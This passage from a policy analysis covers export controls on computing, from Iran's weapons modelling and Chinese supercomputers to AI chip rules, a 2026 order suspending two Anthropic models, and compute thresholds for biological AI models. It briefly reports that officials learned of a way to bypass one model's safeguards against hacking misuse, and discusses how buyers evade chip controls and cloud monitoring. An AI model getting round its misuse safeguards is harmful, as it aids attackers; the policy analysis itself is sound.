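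This argument has an advantage over anonymous briefings because other specialists can check published papers. But a paper shows what its author can calculate, and often gives little indication of why the author wanted the answer. If weapons modelling looks like civilian research from the outside, as Gorwitz and colleagues argue, outsiders could also mistake civilian research for weapons modelling. In 2015 the IAEA could compare Iranian papers with intelligence reports. Neither the American nor the Israeli government appears to have published the 2024 intelligence, so outsiders could not make the same comparison. The public evidence probably justifies no word stronger than "likely", and even that may be slightly too strong.

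According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, American and Israeli analysts disagreed even though they relied on shared intelligence about modelling, explosives experiments and groups of nuclear scientists. The Americans wanted more conclusive signs of weapons work, while the Israelis gave priority to early warning, which would let their government strike before a weapon existed.

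Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* describes the information that Israel had shared with its allies, some of which concerned a planned meeting between the scientists and the commanders of Iran's missile force. Israel concluded that work on fitting a nuclear device to a missile was about to begin. A planned meeting is stronger evidence of intentions than a computer model, but outsiders still could not be sure that Israel had interpreted it correctly.

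The attacks killed many of the scientists. The Israeli military named 11, and media reports brought the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Many of their relatives also died.

### The end of the agreement and of inspections

The agreement was already failing before the war. Iran had begun exceeding its limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given the IAEA most of its tools for checking Section T. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material. The board cited Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites, and did not cite modelling.

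*Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), a Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, gives the agency's account of what followed. Inspectors stopped work when the strikes began, and the agency withdrew them all for their safety at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

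France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the agreement's "snapback" procedure, which let a participant notify the Security Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The three European countries held that the sanctions returned in late September 2025, but Russia called the procedure void. In a joint letter, Iran, Russia and China argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and that the agency's monitoring under it should end, according to Iran International's *Iran, Russia, China question IAEA's mandate after end of UN resolution* (2025).

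The legal disagreement made little practical difference to Section T. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, and it now considered the resolution to have lapsed anyway. There was no longer a working procedure for questioning a suspected weapons model.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces again struck Iran. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful Without Inspectors*. In 2024 American and Israeli officials had found it reassuring that he had given no order to build a bomb, so his death also removed one of the signs they had been watching.

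In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September but could not enter any other facility. The agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met.

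Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Satellite images can provide evidence of repairs to a building, but they would not show whether the surviving scientists had resumed their calculations. If inspectors return, they will probably start with the missing uranium, and they will be working under the ordinary safeguards agreement, which has no equivalent of Section T.

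## Chinese supercomputers and AI chips since 2015

Unlike Iran, China never accepted a ban on weapons modelling, and it admitted American inspectors only on its own terms. By 2006 it could also build clusters from computers below the export threshold. The United States therefore relied less and less on computers' performance ratings. In 2015 it restricted sales to named Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2022 it restricted chips used for AI and parts for any large Chinese supercomputer. In 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and, for a few weeks, to two AI models.

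### Tianhe-2 and the Entity List

Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built with Intel processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013. Intel wanted to supply more, but the US government refused it a licence in late 2014, according to a company spokesman quoted in China Economic Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects*. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List.

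An entry on the list gives an organisation's names and addresses, the items it can't receive without a licence, and how officials will treat licence applications. To add an organisation, officials need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. In its notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) said the university had used American parts in Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, and that both "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but it did not publish its evidence.

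A list of names avoids two problems of the 1990s. Officials do not have to choose a performance threshold, and an exporter cannot easily claim ignorance, as Silicon Graphics did after its sale to Chelyabinsk-70, when the customer is on a public list. But a buyer can evade the list by using another name. In 2019 the bureau reported in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* that the university had kept buying this way, using four addresses that were not on the list.

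Blocking the export of Intel's processors delayed one Chinese supercomputer but did not stop China from building others. The university developed its own accelerator chips for Tianhe-2, and the upgraded machine appeared in the Top500 ranking in 2018, at least two years later than planned. Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, had already taken first place in June 2016. The ban cannot have started China's work on its own processors, because Chinese engineers had built a supercomputer with an earlier Sunway processor in 2011.

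In April 2021 the US Department of Commerce listed seven more organisations. The department's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) names four national supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. Restricting the designers made sense because a Chinese design could still depend on a foreign factory. Phytium, for example, had its chips made in Taiwan. By then China had largely stopped submitting its fastest machines to the Top500, so outsiders knew less about what it had built.

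### Purchases by China's weapons laboratory

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, has been on the Entity List since 1997. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had nevertheless obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020 (summarised in Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*). The chips were made by companies including Intel and Nvidia, and the academy got them from resellers in China.

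The newspaper traced the purchases through procurement documents. It also found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the academy's scientists mentioned using American semiconductors. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the papers concerned maintaining nuclear weapons. According to Straight Arrow News, many of the chips went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

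A dozen is a minimum, since the newspaper could count only the purchases it found. Procurement documents do not show what the academy ran on the chips. But the findings are strong evidence that listing the academy did not cut off its supply. Quinn (2023) reports in *Despite Export Ban, Top Chinese Nuke Lab Uses US Chips* that a former American trade official called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce". A manufacturer can refuse to sell to the academy, but it has little control over a chip that has passed through several Chinese dealers.

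### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced a control that did not depend on the buyer's name. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second. The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly the size of a room 20 metres square and three metres high.

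Exporters need a licence to supply chips or computers, including many ordinary ones, if they know the items are for a supercomputer of this size in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified the controls by saying that such computers, and AI models trained on advanced chips, are used to design weapons of mass destruction and other arms. In 2023 it extended the supercomputer rule to other countries under American arms embargoes.

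The definition covers clusters because it adds up the computing power of all the chips inside the space. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. At eight chips per server, they fill fewer than 200 servers, which fit easily in the space. The definition still applies if the buyer orders the chips from ten dealers and connects them later.

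The volume limit exempts some large commercial data centres whose computers are slower or more spread out. A builder could also avoid the rule by splitting a machine across two buildings and accepting slower communication between them. Less powerful machines fall outside the rule too. Tianhe-2 had a peak speed of about 55 petaflops when it opened, so the computer behind the 2015 listings would not have met the 2022 definition. The rule still applies only if the seller knows, or should know, where the parts are going.

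### Total processing performance

The October 2022 rules also restricted individual AI chips. The measure, which officials named total processing performance (TPP) the following year, is

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This is the basic step in training or running an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

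An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it does twice as many per second, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

TPP covers one chip at a time, so on its own it has the same weakness as MTOPS, because a buyer can link many chips that fall below the threshold. At first the bureau tried to address this by considering connection speed. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were just as fast at arithmetic but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second.

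In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The strictest category now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.4. If a manufacturer cut that design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the same density, so it would still need a licence. If the manufacturer cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside the category. The buyer would then have to make ten chips work together, which is slower and uses more power.

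Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the rule's second category began. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 anyway.

### Licensed sales in 2026

American policy changed in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. A rule of 15 January 2026 let officials consider such sales individually instead of refusing them by default. It applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed.

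Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the approval. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and exports could not take production capacity from those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures. A separate 25 per cent tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The conditions listed include nothing like the log checks and site inspections in the old safeguard plans.

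The checks on buyers also seem to have been weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* recounts that The New York Times found no sign of activity at the address of one approved company, New Matrix, and that the industrial park's managers had no record of it. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm already under American restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

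In July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). By then the main obstacle was probably the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

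Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. If the sales figure included all of those chips, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so Nvidia probably had not counted most of them as sales that quarter. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments. It did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

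### Smuggling and location checks

Some buyers tried to get chips without a licence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which they had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The same day, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers.

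Prosecutions usually come after the chips have left, so members of Congress have proposed tracking chips' locations. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to add some form of location verification to controlled chips and report any that had moved without permission.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

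This would improve on the visits of the 1990s, which China could refuse. But like the remote monitoring proposed then, it would not show what a computer is calculating. It may also drive away customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for tracking chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A location check would also fail to detect a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

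The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such services. The bureau eventually acted without the bill, through a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

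The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which 758 H100s would exceed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total includes all the capacity in linked data centres that share work. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting 400 H100s in each of two such data centres. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership.

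The threshold still allows useful work. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 757 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about four days. That is the level at which a 2023 American order required developers of biological models to report.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

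It will take time to learn how well the rule works, and its legal basis may be open to challenge. The bureau maintains that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since October 2023, although its earlier rule did not clearly prohibit this. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

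### The order to block two AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, an American AI company, that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

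Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the letter gave no details that would let outsiders judge the danger.

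The order had two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A section of the export regulations lets the bureau tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

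Both were an awkward fit. The second concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The order also treated using a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. The government might reply that a foreign laboratory could train a copy on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

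A customer sued on 23 June, and members of the House asked whether the department had followed the required procedure. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations from the restriction on Mythos 5, then withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the department reserved the right to bring the controls back.

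Whatever its legal merits, the order worked faster than any earlier computer control. Anthropic could withdraw its models worldwide because they ran on computers it controlled, whereas Cray could not switch off the supercomputer it sold to Israel. Anthropic could not have done this if users had already downloaded the weights. In January 2025, the US government had planned to require licences for the weights of some advanced models, but it never enforced the requirement. The November rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

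### Whether the chip controls repeat the 1990s

James Lewis argues in *H200* that clustering and faster chips made the MTOPS threshold ineffective, and that the supercomputer controls encouraged China to build its own industry. He expects the AI controls to leave China with stronger chip and AI companies. He also cites American limits on satellites and drones, after which foreign manufacturers took the business.

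Lewis's history of the threshold is accurate, and part of it has happened again with Nvidia's redesigned chips. The claim about China's industry is harder to test, because Chinese engineers were designing supercomputer processors before the 2015 ban and Beijing had its own reasons to want independence. Chinese chips have gained ground since, but partly because Beijing has kept out American ones. Lewis accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but he doubts that this justifies the cost to American companies.

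Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies rented chips abroad and that smugglers took legal risks to supply the Chinese market, which suggests that domestic chips were not an adequate substitute. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Only a few companies build those machines, whereas many companies could assemble a computer in the 1990s.

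Export controls on chips can probably limit AI development more than nuclear weapons simulation. Under the 1995 Stanford test, controls fail once uncontrolled machines are fast enough for a fixed problem. Uncontrolled machines became fast enough for weapons simulation long ago. A single H200, which the United States was prepared to sell to China in 2026, has about 37 times the peak speed of the first ASCI supercomputer, though less memory. For the most advanced AI models, the computing needed is not fixed, because developers keep using more of it for training, so a limit on chips can continue to matter.

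## Applying the same controls to AI biological design

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any AI model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins.

The order counted all the arithmetic used to train a model, whereas the MTOPS thresholds measured a computer's speed, so a developer could not avoid the order by using slower machines or linking many small ones. But it required only a report, not a licence. According to the order's text on GovInfo, companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the finished model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, these included any tests a company had run on whether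 its model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

### Why the threshold for biology was lower

The order did not explain why it set a lower threshold for biological models. One likely reason is that they are much smaller than the language models behind chatbots. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one biological model above 10²³ operations and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of that figure. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered none of them.

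Another possible reason is that biological data could make even a small model dangerous. Hopkins says in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that training data may give some biological models more concerning biological capabilities than much larger general models have. A witness told Canada's parliament that models trained on biological sequences would learn how to make a bioweapon with less computing power, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, but the evidence did not support a claim that strong.

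The biological threshold was never properly tested. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that covered only the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey" (Federal Register (2024)). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finished the rule. The one model that Epoch AI had found above 10²³ came from Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company, and an American reporting rule had little authority over either.

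The word "primarily" also left a gap. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model could be trained with 10²⁵ operations on data that included all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without triggering either threshold, because most of its training data would be text. Such a model might be as capable in biology as a specialised model that developers had to report.

No federal rule appears to have replaced the 10²³ threshold. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the largest biological models used less than a quarter of that. American policy has since concentrated on research funding and synthetic DNA. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 restricted federal money for dangerous research on pathogens. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation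 (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to evaluate advanced models for biological and other security risks.

### What 10²³ operations cost

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice and rents each chip for $3 an hour. One chip then performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²³ operations take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $210,000. A server with eight of these chips would finish them in a year.

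The table applies the same assumptions to three biological models and to the order's general threshold. The figure for ESM3 Large is approximate and comes from Hopkins's statement that Evo 2 is double its size, where "size" apparently means training compute.

| Model or threshold | Training compute (operations) | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | 10²³ | 70,000 | $0.2 million |
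| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10²³ | 420,000 | $1.3 million |
| ESM3 Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 790,000 | $2.4 million |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | $4.7 million |
| General threshold | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $210 million |

Actual costs are probably higher. The developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B used 768 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If the chips ran the whole time, that was about three million chip-hours at only 18 per cent of the A100's peak speed. At that efficiency, 10²³ operations on H100s would cost about $470,000. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, puts the cost of a run of 10²⁴ operations in the high millions of dollars, several times the rate in the table. Developers also pay for trial runs and failures.

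Even if a model at the biological threshold cost a million dollars, that would be a twentieth of what India paid for its first Cray, and many universities and small companies could afford it. Few organisations can afford a model at 10²⁶, and in 2024 the Commerce Department expected its proposed rule to affect at most 15 companies.

### Running a finished model

A weapons laboratory needs a powerful computer every time it runs a large simulation, whereas most of the computing for an AI model happens once, during training.

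As a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter (adjustable weight) for each unit of data it processes. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so it needs about 80 billion operations per letter of DNA. Processing a million letters takes 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of the biological threshold. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do this in under four minutes, although a model this size may need a second chip for memory. Generating new sequences takes longer because the model produces them one letter at a time, but it still needs only a few chips.

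A training threshold does not count any of this use. It may also miss fine-tuning, in which someone adapts a finished model with a little extra training. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security wrote that people can often modify a large model for a few hundred dollars (CNAS 2023). About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey were adapted from an existing model. The order did not specify whether the computing used to train the original model counted towards the adapted model's total.

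### Whether any threshold would pass the Stanford test

Under the Stanford test, a useful threshold must be above what people can get anyway and below what the dangerous work requires. For biological models, the lower bound depends on which models people can download. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, published Evo 2's weights in 2025, so anyone can download a model that took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That already puts the lower bound at more than 22 times the order's threshold.

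Evo 2's developers left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of its training data, so it is not a complete substitute for a model trained for a weapons programme. A limit on computing would not address this gap in the data.

The upper bound is harder to find. In 1998 the Energy Department could estimate the computing that India's and Pakistan's weapons designers might use, because its own laboratories did similar work. No comparable public estimate appears to exist for biological weapons. The available evidence suggests the figure would be low. Epoch AI reports that leading specialised protein models, which predict properties such as structure, use about a tenth as much training compute as leading protein language models. Its 2026 survey concludes that the availability and quality of data hold back biological AI more than computing does, and that computing might matter even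 less for misuse. If the figure is low, there may be no usable range for a threshold.

The danger is also uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) found that research on it is immature and often speculative. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible, and that policies written for chatbots may do little to reduce this risk.

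No compute threshold would separate dangerous work from ordinary research. Most of the largest biological models have ordinary scientific uses, while a small model trained on sensitive data could fall far below any limit. Nearly half the models in the 2026 survey design proteins or small molecules, which is routine work in drug development.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes two triggers for government oversight of biological models to address this problem. The first covers models trained with very large amounts of computing, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large quantities of biological data. The second covers models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data. No biological model in Epoch AI's survey comes near 10²⁶ operations, so for now only the second trigger would have any effect.

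### The dispute over compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for controlling AI through computing. Large training runs need so much hardware and electricity that outsiders can detect them. Governments can also deny people the chips, and officials can count the operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to detect, withhold or measure. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged risks, including that spies might target the information companies disclosed to regulators.

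In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy mistook a convenient measure, the computing used to build an AI system, for the danger itself. The "mirage" is the belief that the danger of a system such as a large language model (LLM) depends mainly on that computing. They cite small models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, and a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied warships. None of these models needs nearly as much computing as the largest training runs.

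They also think compute thresholds are politically unstable. Because officials never defined what they meant by AI weaponisation, they could change the limits when commercial priorities changed, as they did when they approved H200 sales to China. Similarly, officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS thresholds without assessing how foreign militaries would use the computers.

Gupta and Reddie's military examples do not involve biology, but their argument probably applies better to biological tools than to general models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats a threshold as a way to pick out models that warrant further scrutiny. That can work even if computing is a poor measure of danger, as long as most of the dangerous models are above the threshold. This assumption is reasonable for the most capable general models but weak for biological tools.

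Gupta and Reddie would instead judge systems by what they can do, using regularly updated tests. This addresses the actual concern, but the testers have to know that a model exists and get access to it. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, and testing all of those models would take far more work than dealing with 15 companies. Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition of weaponisation also includes any system capable of designing novel pathogens, whatever its developer intended, so it could cover some legitimate research tools.

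### Laboratory data in place of test data

Computing was only one part of a nuclear weapons programme. The table matches four others with their nearest biological counterparts.

| Nuclear weapons | Biological design | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Laboratory measurements | Much of the data is public, and experiments cause no detectable explosion |
| Weapons code | Model weights | Developers publish many of them |
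| Fissile material | Organisms, DNA and laboratory supplies | Widely available for ordinary research |
| Security safeguard plan | Monitoring by cloud and AI companies | Covers only work on the provider's computers |

The first match is fairly close, because weapons designers check a code against test data and biologists check a model's predictions in the laboratory. Biological models may depend on measurements even more than weapons codes do, because they learn their patterns from data, whereas physicists write many of a weapons code's equations.

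The nuclear powers keep their test data secret, but most biological sequences are in public databases. A country can also produce new biological measurements in an ordinary laboratory without alerting anyone abroad. The case for controls is strongest for the small part of the data that shows what sequences do. Researchers know the sequences of billions of proteins but understand the functions of only a small fraction in detail. Hopkins is particularly concerned about new datasets on how easily pathogens spread or evade immunity.

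Several proposals would restrict access to such data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes Biosecurity Data Levels, which place stricter controls on datasets that AI users could more easily misuse. Hopkins discusses a similar scale, from open access, through identity checks, to access for accredited users only. She would make compliance a condition of federal research funding and of access to government-funded computing.

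GISAID, an international database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, already checks its users. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, 38 models used its data, so access rules evidently don't have to prevent legitimate modelling. But such rules would do little to restrict data that is already public, and American funding conditions would not bind a foreign weapons programme with its own laboratories.

### Model weights in place of weapons codes

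A stolen weapons code is of limited use without test data and experienced designers. A biological model's weights contain much of what the model learned from its training data, so someone who copies them also gets part of the data's value.

Biologists routinely share their models, whereas weapons laboratories guard their codes. According to Epoch AI, developers published the weights of about 23 per cent of the models in the 2026 survey and the code for running 58 per cent. Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguard against misuse. Such safeguards were documented for 95 per cent of the most advanced language models and 1.4 per cent of all the others. Users who have the weights can remove some safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw their copies.

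Any check on a model with open weights therefore has to happen before release. Hopkins suggests that CAISI choose a very small number of biological models for evaluation, based on their training data, capabilities and computing, and offer to test them under voluntary agreements. The government could manage this, but a developer could refuse, and the tests would not cover models built abroad in secret.

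### Materials and synthetic DNA

Fissile material is the part of the nuclear precedent with the weakest counterpart in biology. A state cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either usually takes a large industrial effort, and inspectors can measure the material in kilograms. Thousands of laboratories buy the supplies used in biological work, and organisms reproduce, so inspectors could not account for biological materials in the same way.

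Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a partial substitute for controls on computing. Companies make DNA to order from a digital sequence, so they can check the sequence and the customer before making the DNA. These checks do not depend on which AI model produced the design or how much computing the model used.

The AI Action Plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that make these checks, and would enforce the rule rather than rely on voluntary statements. It also calls for companies to share information about suspicious customers, because no supplier can see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Executive Order 14292 called for a revised screening framework by August 2025. According to Homeland Security Newswire's news roundup, *Our Picks*, Science reported in late 2026 that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA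 and that biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also recommends oversight of the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

### Monitoring by cloud and AI companies

A cloud company is in a better position than Cray was to monitor a customer, because it keeps the computer in its own building, holds the logs, and can cut the customer off. Executive Order 14110 tried to use these advantages by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The rules would also require the companies' foreign resellers to check each customer's identity and keep records of names, addresses, payments and IP addresses.

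This part of the order was concerned with hacking, and its interim threshold for these reports was 10²⁶ operations. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a biological model with 10²³ operations on an American cloud without triggering a report.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses what providers could do now. Billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Customers can also divide a job among several providers.

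Neither method shows what a model is learning. A provider could set an alert at 70,000 chip-hours, but the alert would flag many companies training medium-sized language models. To identify the biological models, the provider would have to ask customers about their data or inspect it. Supercomputer buyers objected to similar scrutiny in the 1990s.

Some researchers propose building counters into chips, which would extend monitoring to computers outside the cloud. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the counters, and another four years to get them into wide use. Even then, the counters would measure the amount of computing but not its purpose.

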